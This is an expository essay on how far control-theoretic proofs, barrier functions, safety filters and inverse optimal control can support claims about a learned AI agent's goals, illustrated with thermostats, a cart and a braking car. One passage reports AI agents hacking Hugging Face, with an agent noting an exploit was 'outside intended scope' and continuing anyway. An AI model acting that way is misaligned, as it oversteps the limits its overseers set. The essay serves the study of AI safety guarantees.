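# What control-theoretic guarantees can establish about the values of learned AI agents

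## What a guarantee says and what a claim about values says

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as furnaces, aircraft and power grids. Its characteristic result is a guarantee, a theorem that a system will settle at a target or will never leave a set of conditions its designers accept. Researchers now prove similar theorems about AI agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and choose actions to pursue an objective. Many of these agents are learned, meaning that a training process, not a programmer, determined how they act.

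People who worry about AI usually want to know whether an agent pursues goals that people endorse, and whether it will keep doing so in new situations. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, illustrates why this matters with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Whether a guarantee can support a claim about an agent's goals depends on exactly what the guarantee and the claim mean, which a very small machine is enough to show.

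### A thermostat and its proof

A thermostat reads the temperature once a minute and switches a heater. The room temperature at minute t, written T(t), is the *state*: the variables that, in a given model, fix how the system will evolve from now on. The *policy*, or controller, is the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. Here the rule is "heater on if the reading is below 20 degrees, otherwise off". The *plant model* consists of the equations for how the world responds to those actions:

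- heater on: T(t+1) = T(t) + h(t), with h(t) between 0.1 and 0.3
- heater off: T(t+1) = T(t) − c(t), with c(t) between 0 and 0.2

Nobody knows h(t) and c(t) in advance, since they depend on the weather and on whether a window is open. Engineers call such unknowns *disturbances*, and the model allows any sequence of them within the bounds. The policy and the plant running together form the *closed loop*. The *specification* is the formal statement of what the system must do or avoid. In this case, it is that a room which starts between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees stays in that range.

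The proof has two cases. If the room is in the band and below 20, the heater is on, and the next temperature is between 19.6 and 20.3. If the room is in the band and at 20 or above, the heater is off, and the next temperature is between 19.8 and 20.5. In both cases the room is still in the band a minute later, so by induction it stays there forever. A room that starts cold also reaches the band. From 15 degrees, it gains at least 0.1 degrees a minute and reaches 20 within 50 minutes. For systems with many variables, instead of checking cases, engineers use a Lyapunov function (a quantity that falls along every trajectory, which proves convergence) or a barrier function (one whose sign and rate of change prove that the system never leaves a set).

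Every guarantee of this sort consists of a model, a property, and a proof that the property holds for every starting state and every disturbance the model allows. *SMC-ES* (2026), which presents a method for synthesising verified control policies, makes this dependence on the model part of its definitions by pairing each system with an environment model of the possible starting states and disturbances. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) apply the same structure to AI in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call for a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

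Most of what can go wrong with a guarantee comes from the model. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which holds for the model, from an operational one, which holds for the physical system in its surroundings. If the abstract guarantee holds and its assumptions are true, the operational guarantee follows. The thermostat proof assumed that the reading equals the room temperature, which the equations above do not mention. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a report on certifying safety-critical software, also uses a room-temperature regulator as a worked example, and it treats sensed and actual temperature as separate quantities.

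That care seems to be unusual. In 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, Li and colleagues found that 8.5 per cent of the assumptions were about sensing and perception, while 53.8 per cent were about modelling. They suspect that many authors assume accurate sensors without saying so. Small doubts about the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε) to the power n. If ε is 0.001 and the proof covers 1,000 steps, that is about 37 per cent.

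### Three readings of "the agent has goal G"

A claim about values, unlike a guarantee, has no standard structure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the usual definition of alignment covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. Research therefore addresses behaviour in practice. Without an agreed definition, people use "the agent has goal G" in at least three ways.

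On the *as-if* reading, the agent behaves as though it were maximising G. This is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, the practice of ascribing beliefs and goals to a system because doing so predicts what it will do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a formal version, in which a decision is directed at a utility function to the extent that assuming the system is optimising that function predicts the decision well.

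The *dispositional* reading adds that the agent would keep serving G if conditions changed. Similarly, dispositionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

On the *representational* reading, something inside the agent represents G and drives its choices. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes having a goal in roughly this way, as a mental state that orients behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. Both conditions matter, because an agent may represent something that does not drive its choices. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of these agents, from an investigation by the evaluation group METR, writing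 that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that the agent should continue anyway. If that text is any guide to what went on inside the agent, the agent represented the limit but did not act on it.

A claim about values needs at least the dispositional reading, because it covers situations the agent has not yet met.

### Two thermostats with one proof

Suppose one thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees and another keeps its sensor reading at 20 degrees. Both have a sensor on the wall, but the first also has a thermometer in the ceiling, which it follows whenever the two disagree. As long as the wall sensor stays where the installer put it, both thermostats switch the heater on and off at the same moments.

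The proof above applies unchanged to both "it is keeping the room at 20" and "it is keeping the reading at 20". Its model assumes that the reading equals the room temperature, so the two descriptions predict the same switching in every history the model allows. A behavioural proof can therefore support an as-if goal, but it equally supports every other goal that fits the same behaviour. Theorists call such a goal unidentifiable.

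Suppose somebody moves the wall sensor to a sunny windowsill, where its output is five degrees above the room temperature. The sensor thermostat holds the sill at 20 and lets the room fall to 15, while the room thermostat still holds the room at 20. An engineer who expected this could have modelled it by letting the sensor's output differ from the room temperature by up to five degrees. The proof would then succeed for the room thermostat and fail for the sensor thermostat. So a behavioural proof can establish the dispositional reading too, but only for the changes written into the model.

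The better device has the same problem. Somebody could move the ceiling thermometer as well, which would show whether the device kept the room at 20 or only kept two readings at 20. Rajcic and Søgaard make this point with a mouse in a maze, which may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Each further test distinguishes between some candidate goals but leaves finer distinctions unresolved.

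A proof of this kind cannot establish claims about values under the representational reading. If we replaced the room thermostat's circuitry with a lookup table that gives the same outputs, every theorem about temperatures and switching would still hold, although the internals would be quite different. One could try to prove something about the internals directly. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification under which an AI never gives advice that it "believes" to be harmful, and observe that verifying it would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is hard for a black box.

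Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic, concluding that goals have no unique signature inside a system and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. One failed probe on toy networks is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a system's goal can be read from its weights.

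Some guarantees deliberately leave out the agent's goals. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines a *safety envelope* using states that are unacceptable whatever the agent's goals, and an agent satisfies it only if no policy the agent may generate can reach them. This property is stronger than the thermostat's but less informative about values, because a proof of it covers every policy the agent might adopt, including those that serve bad goals. The proof is therefore no evidence about which goal the agent has.

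### Rewards and learned policies

You can read a programmed thermostat's rule in its manual, but a learned agent has no manual that states its rule. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) takes reinforcement learning as its main case. In this method, the designer supplies a *reward function*, which gives states and actions a numerical score, and the agent improves by trial and error at collecting a high long-run total. The resulting policy is stored as a large set of numbers that nobody wrote.

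A designer who wants a warm room might intend the reward −|T − 20|, which is highest when the room is at exactly 20. But the training program has to compute the reward from a measurement, so the actual reward is −|reading − 20|. While the sensor stays put, the two formulas give the same number, and training cannot favour a policy aimed at the room's temperature over one aimed at the reading. Which policy results depends on the learning algorithm and on chance.

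The reward function also doesn't show what the trained agent is after. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a thermostat-like reward. Each agent had three internal "needs" that grew with time, and it earned reward equal to the drop in D, the sum of their squares. Over an episode, these drops add up to D at the start minus D at the end, so no agent could earn more than the starting value of 0.75 from them. Agents could earn up to 1 more by fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal square. Some agents also had an action that reset the needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without that action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

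Under this reward, the best policy uses the reset once or twice and then still solves the task. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer sampled, some route to the goal earned more than 0.75. The trained agents' choices stayed close to random, so the explanation that they preferred the shortcut is wrong, or at least incomplete. These were small agents in a grid world, but somebody who had read the reward function and predicted that they would maximise it would have been wrong about nearly all of them. The reward was therefore not their goal, even on the as-if reading.

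### What "endorsed" might mean

The other half of the claim, that people endorse the goal, is no more precise. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI might align with, and a household thermostat can illustrate all six.

A heating controller could follow *instructions*, and keep an empty house at 20 degrees for a month because the dial is set to 20. It could follow *expressed intentions*, and recognise that the owner didn't mean to heat an empty house. It could follow *revealed preferences*, learned from how people have set the dial in the past, or *informed preferences*, the settings they would choose if they were rational and knew what the heating cost. It could serve the occupant's *interests*, and keep a frail man's bedroom warmer than he would himself. Or it could act on *values*, and do what it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society, which might include considering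 neighbours, animals and people not yet born.

Gabriel finds a problem with each possible target for alignment. An agent that follows instructions literally can produce a result nobody wanted, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions can be ill-informed or cruel. Past choices reveal little about what people want in emergencies, which they rarely face, and people who have had little learn to want little. A fully informed person may still want to hurt somebody. An act can serve someone's interests and still be wrong, as theft may. Values come closest to what Gabriel is looking for, but somebody must still decide whose values the agent should follow.

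A proof takes its specification as given, so its target is whichever of these the specification encodes. The band from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees encodes an instruction, and a more rigorous proof would not change that. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification at all, to level 7, which completely encodes everything people might want in all contexts. With a level 7 specification and a true model, a proof about behaviour would show that the agent acts as people endorse, whatever its motives. Engineers routinely write much narrower specifications, for instance that a robot avoids collisions or that a controlled system stays in a safe region. As Gabriel remarks, an AI can be safe and reliable and still be a long way from what people truly want.

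People also have to specify the intended goal beforehand. Großmann points out that if they reconstruct it after something has gone wrong, almost any harm will count as misalignment, even though an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none.

### The case for ignoring motives

Some researchers think most of this is irrelevant to safety. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, and that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. A theorem that rules out an action therefore constrains hostile and friendly agents equally. People also need not trust the AI that wrote the proof, since checking a proof takes little computation and does not depend on whether that AI is aligned.

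Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, would not deploy the most powerful neural networks. In his proposal, a human writes a specification, an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a checker of about 300 lines of Python confirms the proof. In November 2025 he reported that AI systems had produced such programs and proofs for 82 per cent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that their kind of guarantee holds even if the AI remains uninterpretable.

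A guarantee can make an agent's motives irrelevant, but only for harms that somebody has specified, and only when those harms arise in ways the model includes. If a boiler has a separate valve that cuts the gas at 25 degrees, the choice of thermostat no longer matters for overheating, but the valve does nothing for a room at 15. Tegmark and Omohundro postpone the question of how to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier properties, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

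Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers to doubts about the world model. First, every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Second, if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. The second answer is weaker than it looks, because the AI could have such a model while the people who check the proof do not.

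## Proofs that a system converges or stays in a safe set

The thermostat's proof needed only two cases because its state is a single number and its rule has two branches. A vehicle has a position and a speed that change continuously and affect each other, so nobody could list its cases. Control theorists instead look for one function of the state, such as a Lyapunov or barrier function, whose changes they can bound in every state.

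### Lyapunov's direct method

Consider a cart of mass 1 kg on a straight track, with position x and velocity v. Its task is to come to rest at x = 0, and its motor applies the force u = −x − √3·v. The first term pulls the cart towards 0 and the second damps its motion. The closed loop is

- dx/dt = v
- dv/dt = −x − √3·v

In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system converges without solving its equations. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) give the conditions in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a review of the field. The method needs a function V, a sort of abstract energy, that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. V must also lie between two increasing functions of the distance from the target, so a small V always means a small distance. If V never rises as the system runs, the target is *stable*, meaning a system that starts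 close enough stays close. If V falls everywhere except at the target, by an amount that grows with the distance, the target is *asymptotically stable*, meaning the system also converges to it.

For the cart, V = √3x² + 2xv + √3v² works. Writing r² for x² + v², V always lies between 0.73r² and 2.73r², which settles the first condition. The chain rule gives the second:

dV/dt = (2√3x + 2v)·v + (2x + 2√3v)·(−x − √3v) = −2x² − 2√3xv − 4v²

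The middle term is positive when x and v have opposite signs, so we complete the square to find the sign of the sum. This gives −2(x + (√3/2)v)² − (5/2)v², which is zero when x and v are both zero and negative everywhere else. The cart therefore converges from any starting state. The same algebra shows that dV/dt is at most −r², so V shrinks by at least 30 per cent every second.

Anybody can check this in a few minutes. Finding V is harder because no general method exists for nonlinear systems, and some researchers now train neural networks to serve as V. The argument does not depend on which objective, if any, the cart's controller optimises.

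### Convergence without safety

Suppose there is a wall at x = 1.2 metres, and the cart starts at x = 1, moving outwards at 1 m/s. In the first half second V would fall from 5.46 to 2.68, as the proof requires, but the cart would also reach 1.23 metres, so it would hit the wall. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with an inverted pendulum. The controller brings the pendulum upright, but on the way the angle and speed leave the set that the designers had marked as safe.

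In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) relate these two kinds of proof to a distinction in computer science that dates to Leslie Lamport in 1977. A *safety* property requires that bad things never happen, and a *liveness* property requires that good things eventually do. Staying in a set is a safety property and convergence is a liveness property. A system can be safe in this sense without doing anything useful, like a car that never leaves the garage.

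A Lyapunov function does provide some safety. Since V never rises, a cart that starts in a region V ≤ c stays there, and the region V ≤ 1.66 doesn't reach the wall. But this test is stricter than necessary. A cart at rest at x = 1.1 fails it, with V = 2.10, although the cart would roll back towards 0. Ames and colleagues call such conditions overly restrictive because they make every smaller region V ≤ c invariant too, so the system can never move to a higher V, even when it has plenty of room.

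### Barrier functions and the braking car

A set is *invariant* if the closed-loop system never leaves it once inside. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved a test for sets of states defined by h ≥ 0, where h is a smooth function whose gradient is nonzero on the boundary, h = 0. Such a set is invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point, which means that a system on the boundary must be moving along it or back inside. According to Ames and colleagues, later mathematicians rediscovered this result several times.

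Suppose a car is at distance d from an obstacle and moving towards it at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most a = 5 m/s². The specification is that the car must not hit the obstacle, so the safe set is d ≥ 0. No controller can make that whole set invariant. For example, a car 10 metres away at 20 m/s is still in the set, but it will hit the obstacle even under full braking. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that violate no constraint now can still lead to states from which failure is unavoidable.

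The proof therefore needs a smaller set. Ames and colleagues describe one way to find it. Choose an evasive manoeuvre, here full braking, and give each state the smallest distance to the obstacle that the car would reach if it began the manoeuvre at once. Full braking from speed v uses up v²/(2a) metres, so the function is

h = d − v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop, and h is whatever distance remains beyond that.

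Nagumo's condition restricts the car only where h = 0. A driver could hold 20 m/s until exactly 40 metres from the obstacle and would then have to brake at full force instantly. The modern barrier condition applies everywhere in the set:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some constant α > 0

h may fall quickly when it is large, but its permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h approaches zero. The set is invariant because the condition implies that h multiplied by e^(αt) never falls, so h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative. Ames and colleagues allow more general increasing functions of h in place of αh. They also prove a converse for closed and bounded sets: if any controller can keep the set invariant, then h satisfies a condition of this form.

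For the car, d falls at rate v, and braking at b reduces v at rate b, so dh/dt = −v + vb/a. Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

At d = 50 metres and v = 20 m/s, h is 10. With α = 0.5 per second, the car must brake by at least 5 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.75 m/s². At the same speed, it doesn't need to brake at 80 metres, but must brake at the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. The value of α is a design preference. With α = 2, the car could hold 20 m/s until 50 metres from the obstacle, but would then have to brake more abruptly.

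### Safety filters

The inequality for b can be used to build a *safety filter*, a component that replaces any proposed action that would lead out of the safe set. Ames and colleagues implement it as a small optimisation problem, which a computer solves at every instant to find the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy the barrier condition. For the car at 50 metres, the filter leaves the driver's braking unchanged if it is at least 3.75 m/s², and otherwise brakes at 3.75 m/s², even if the driver steps on the accelerator.

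The filter needs the state, the plant model and the proposed action to do this, but not the reasons behind the proposal. Schoellig and colleagues describe safety filters as "independent of the control policy". This makes them attractive for learned policies, which often have no guarantees of their own. For model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no plant model, the same review lists the guarantees as "none intrinsic". Engineers have applied safety filters well beyond toy problems. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns their use on the VISTA F-16, a test version of the fighter jet.

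Some filters work without an explicit barrier function. A *predictive* safety filter simulates what would follow a proposed action and searches for a backup trajectory that leads into a small set already known to be invariant. If it finds one, it allows the action. If not, it changes the action as little as possible to make such a trajectory available. This shifts computation from the design stage to when the system is running. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) had to add conditions to make such a filter guarantee convergence as well as constraint satisfaction.

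Convergence and safety can conflict. Ames and colleagues put a Lyapunov condition for convergence and a barrier condition for safety into one optimisation problem, and let the program relax the Lyapunov condition to keep the barrier condition. The system may then stay safe but get stuck before reaching its goal. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists this deadlock among the open problems for filters on learning agents, along with the worse case in which no available action satisfies the constraint.

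### The largest set that can be kept safe

A hand-made barrier function may certify a needlessly small safe set, while Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the method as a game between a controller, chosen to keep the system out of forbidden states, and a disturbance, chosen to force it into them. In one example, two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart, and the method treats one as the controller and the other as the disturbance.

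The computation works backwards from the forbidden states. It assigns each state a value, the smallest margin from the forbidden region that the system will ever have if the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. This value function solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs partial differential equation. Where the value is negative, some disturbance leads to failure whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the largest set that a controller can keep safe, and the solution also provides that controller.

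At every instant, the disturbance can depend on the controller's current choice. Real wind doesn't respond to a pilot's choices, but as Bansal and colleagues explain, one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for the control the pilot has chosen, and a guarantee has to cover it.

The braking car faces no disturbance and full braking is its best response, so reachability analysis gives the function h found above. Problems with more variables are much harder because the standard method computes the value function on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, while a system with six variables needs a trillion. Schoellig and colleagues note that this growth limits the method for high-dimensional systems and has led researchers to approximate the value function, sometimes by learning it.

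### When the plant model is wrong

The car's guarantee assumes that it can brake at 5 m/s². If the road is wet and allows only 3 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 67 metres, and the car is 50 metres from the obstacle. The filter commands 3.75 m/s² and soon more, but the tyres deliver only 3, so the car reaches the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 3 × 50) = 10 m/s. The proof is valid, but its assumption about braking is false. Ames and colleagues point out that barrier conditions also drive a system back into the set if noise has pushed it out. That doesn't help here, because once h is negative the condition requires braking harder than 5 m/s², which even a dry road would not allow.

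Alan and colleagues ran into a very similar problem with a real truck. Their barrier function was the distance to the vehicle ahead minus a minimum distance that depended on both speeds, and their model assumed that the truck accelerates and brakes exactly as commanded. In simulation, the filtered truck kept its distance when the leading vehicle braked hard, but in the physical experiments it consistently came too close. The actual acceleration lagged behind the commanded one, and the two differed by up to about 4 m/s².

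The standard remedy is to widen the model so that it includes the error. For the car, setting a = 3 would make the filter intervene at 107 metres instead of 80 at a speed of 20 m/s. The new guarantee holds on both wet and dry roads, but the car brakes unnecessarily on dry ones. A robust barrier condition must hold for every disturbance within a stated bound, and a larger bound makes the system more conservative.

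Alan and colleagues chose a compromise called *input-to-state safety*. They treated the truck's lag as a disturbance of up to 4.5 m/s² and made the filter brake earlier and harder. The resulting theorem guarantees only that the truck stays in a set larger than the original, whose size depends on the disturbance. With one group of settings, the theorem allowed the truck to come up to 4.38 metres closer than the specified distance, but in the experiments it always had at least 0.35 metres to spare. Across all nine groups, the truck kept the original distance in five and came too close in four. All nine results were consistent with the theorem, which shows that a weak guarantee rules out little. For the simplest version of the method, the permitted shortfall was between 40 and 253 metres, and Alan and colleagues call those guarantees "nearly meaningless".

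The 4.5 m/s² was also an estimate, made by rounding up the largest difference seen in the experiments. The theorem therefore covers a heavier load or hotter brakes only if they don't make the lag worse.

Engineers can sometimes improve on a guessed bound by analysing what the model left out. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) considers a slow system, such as a robot arm, with a fast component that the designer has ignored, such as its motors. It proves that a certificate for the simplified system carries over to the full one under certain conditions. The simplified system must satisfy the barrier condition with a margin η, so that dh/dt ≥ −αh + η. The ignored component must settle reliably when the rest of the system is held still, and it must be fast enough compared with the rest. The faster it is, the larger the set that the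 theorem certifies. An engineer can check these conditions only for a component they know the model omits.

### Random disturbances

Planning for the worst disturbance within a bound is often too pessimistic, because that disturbance may be very rare. The alternative is to give each disturbance a probability. But *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) observes that in discrete time, a system with unbounded noise will eventually leave the set with probability 1. Researchers therefore prove that it stays inside for a given number of steps with a given probability. If the chance of leaving is at most δ at each step, the chance of staying inside for H steps is at least (1 − δ)^H. A car whose filter acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so δ must be below about 3 in 10 million for the car to have a 99 per cent chance of staying safe for the hour.

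Another approach, which *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces to work by Kushner in 1967, bounds the risk over a whole run. It assigns each state a non-negative score that is at least 1 in every forbidden state, and requires a proof that the average score rises by at most c per step. The chance of reaching a forbidden state within H steps is then at most the initial score plus cH. If the initial score is 0.01 and c is 0.00001, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 2 per cent.

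*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed to prove that a continuous-time system stays in the safe set forever with probability 1 if the expected rate of change of the barrier function h is at least −h. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted this with an uncontrolled particle that moves by pure Brownian motion, where the safe set is x ≥ 0 and h = x. The expected rate of change of x is 0, which is at least −x everywhere in the set, so the condition holds. But a particle that starts at 0 is below 0 with probability one half at any given later time.

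The faulty proof advanced through successive moments at which h crosses a certain level. For Brownian motion, all those moments coincide, so the argument never gets past the first. So and colleagues list five later papers that had used the theorem. They prove a correct version, which requires the push away from the boundary, relative to the noise, to grow at least roughly as fast as 1/h as h approaches zero. A real car's brakes have a maximum force, so the car cannot meet this condition if the noise persists right up to the boundary.

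Reinforcement learning researchers often accept a weaker guarantee than proof that a system always stays in a safe set. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a common formulation bounds only the expected total cost of violations, so an agent can satisfy the bound and still break the constraint occasionally.

### What the wider models still assume

The proofs so far also assume that the controller knows the state. If it has only an estimate, the system can also fail because the estimate is wrong. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) splits the risk into the probability that the estimated h falls below some threshold and the probability that the true h is negative while the estimate stays above that threshold. The bound on this risk gets weaker as the time horizon grows. It also requires a probability model of the sensor's errors, and a model written for the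 earlier thermostat would have left out the error caused by the sunny windowsill.

Learned plant models have the same weakness. Schoellig and colleagues describe how engineers fit a model to data, bound the remaining error, and use that bound in a robust or stochastic proof. The bound also depends on assumptions. For example, Bayesian linear regression, a common technique, gives overconfident bounds if the modeller chooses the wrong family of functions. Every extension in this literature usefully weakens an assumption, but some assumption about the world always remains.

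The assumptions become much harder to justify when people are part of the plant. *Human-AI Safety* proposes applying safety filters to conversations, such as a filter that would change an AI's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The plant model would then have to predict what a person will do after reading a sentence, while the car's plant model is one equation about braking.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys a more cautious design. A language model sets targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with a stability proof runs the machine at millisecond intervals. Du and Chan treat the language model's output as an ideal choice plus an error, and assume that the error is rarely large. If so, the disturbance it causes to the controller is also rarely large, and the usual theorems apply. They present this as a design template,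 not a theorem, and report that most such systems lack stability proofs.

Even a complete proof on this template would do little to support a claim about values. It leaves the ideal choice as an unspecified symbol and assumes that the language model stays close to it, which is most of what a claim about values would have to establish. If the language model picks the wrong depot, the inner controller will still bring the truck there as stably as usual.

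### What the car's certificate establishes

If the car's model is right and the road does allow 5 m/s², a car that starts with h ≥ 0 never hits the obstacle. This holds for any driver, including a careless or malicious one, or a learned policy that nobody understands.

Alan and colleagues note that whether h is a valid barrier function depends on h and the dynamics, not on any particular controller, so an engineer can finish the whole proof before anyone has decided who will drive or where. The filter allows any driver who brakes in time, whatever the purpose of the trip. For example, an ambulance driver and a bank robber who approach the obstacle at 20 m/s must both brake at 3.75 m/s² or more when they are 50 metres away. If both brake harder than that on their own, the filter never intervenes, and its records for the two trips look alike.

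## What a controller's success implies about its objective

The braking certificate holds for any driver, so we can learn little, if anything, from it about what a particular driver wants. The cart's proof concerns one specific rule, u = −x − √3·v, and one might hope to work backwards from that rule to an objective. Control theorists call this *inverse optimal control*. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, posed the problem as finding the criterion function "or functions" that lead to a given optimal policy under given constraints. More than one criterion can lead to the same policy.

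### An objective for the cart

A *running cost* is a charge that accrues every second, and an optimal controller keeps the total as low as possible. Suppose the cart pays x² + v² + u² per second, so that it pays for being away from 0, for moving and for using its motor. We can call this the rest cost. If V is the Lyapunov function from the cart's stability proof, √3x² + 2xv + √3v², a little algebra gives, for any motor force u,

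x² + v² + u² = −dV/dt + (u + x + √3v)²

Over a run that ends at rest at 0, the term −dV/dt adds up to the starting value of V, which no controller can change. A run that never settles there has infinite total cost. The squared term adds zero if u = −x − √3v throughout the run, and a positive amount otherwise. So the cart's rule is optimal for the rest cost, and V is its *value function*, the lowest total cost achievable from each state. From rest at one metre, that total is √3, or about 1.73.

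Not every stable rule has an objective of this type. Rudolf Kalman showed which ones do in his 1964 paper, *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* He considered linear plants with one input that can steer the whole state, linear rules that stabilise them, and costs consisting of u² plus a non-negative quadratic function of the state. A rule is optimal for some such cost exactly when |1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω, where L(iω) describes how the plant and the rule together amplify and delay a signal of that frequency around the loop. For the rules u = −x − kv, this condition reduces to k ≥ √2. With k = 1 the cart still converges, but a matching cost would need the coefficient k² − 2 = −1 on v², and that term would lower the cost as the cart's speed increased.

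Freeman and Kokotović (1996), in *Inverse Optimality in Robust Stabilization*, allowed many more costs. For nonlinear plants in which the control enters linearly, they started from a *control Lyapunov function*, a function V that can be decreased by some available action at every state except the target. They showed that every such V is the value function of some meaningful cost, meaning one that penalizes both distance from the target and control effort, with a weight on effort that may vary from state to state. Their result also covers disturbances, provided some action decreases V despite the worst of them. *Generating a robustly stabilizable class of nonlinear systems* (2021) restates this case as V solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation of a game against the disturbance.

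This theorem gives an objective for V and for a controller built from V, which may differ from the original controller. In the cart example, the objective comes from how fast V falls when the motor delivers only half the force that the rule commands. That rate is exactly x² + v² per second, which is the state-dependent part of the rest cost. One can construct a cost for other rules by working in reverse. Starting with a rule that pushes V downhill and makes it fall, one doubles the rule and sets the state-dependent part of the cost equal to the rate at which V fell before the doubling. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, credits Sepulchre, Jankovic and Kokotovic with the general result that any such rule becomes optimal for a meaningful cost once it is multiplied by two or more.

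Krstic does the same for safety filters. The standard filter makes the smallest sufficient correction at each instant, but it isn't optimal over an infinite horizon. Doubling its correction makes it optimal for a cost function that penalises both closeness to the boundary and departures from the operator's command. The engineer can therefore give the filter an objective, in the mathematical sense, just by changing a gain. In Krstic's simplest example, a point moves towards a wall at the speed the filter allows. If the point is one metre away and the operator commands 1.5 m/s, the standard filter allows 1 m/s and the doubled filter allows 0.5 m/s. If the operator commands 3 m/s at the same distance, the doubled filter makes the point move away from the wall at 1 m/s.

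An objective obtained this way is a by-product of the proof. It shows that the controller behaves as if it were pursuing that objective, but not that the designer intended it or that anything in the controller represents it.

### Many objectives for one rule

The cart's objective isn't even unique. The same rule stays optimal if we add 2cxv to the rest cost, for any constant c between −1 and 1. These limits keep the running cost from going negative. Since v is the rate of change of x, 2xv is the rate of change of x². Over a whole run, the extra term adds up to −c times the square of the starting position, which the controller can't affect.

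These objectives can look very different. With c = 1, the running cost is (x + v)² + u², which we can call the approach cost. Its state term, (x + v)², is zero when the cart moves toward 0 at a speed equal to its distance from 0. With c = −1, the running cost is (x − v)² + u², and the state term is zero when the cart moves away from 0 at that speed. The optimal controller for this second cost still brings the cart to rest at 0, because moving away forever would take more and more force.

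In *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, Casti (1980) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two cost functions to produce the same control rule when the dynamics are fixed. Similarly, different reward functions in reinforcement learning can produce the same policy.

Observing a controller may not determine its cost, partly because the control rule can contain fewer numbers than the cost has unknown coefficients. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take the first action and then plan again. With n state variables, m controls and a purely quadratic cost, the resulting rule contains mn numbers, so observing it can determine at most mn unknown cost coefficients. The cart has two state variables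 and one control, so its rule contains two numbers, but its cost has three unknown coefficients, for x², xv and v², even after we set the coefficient of u² to 1.

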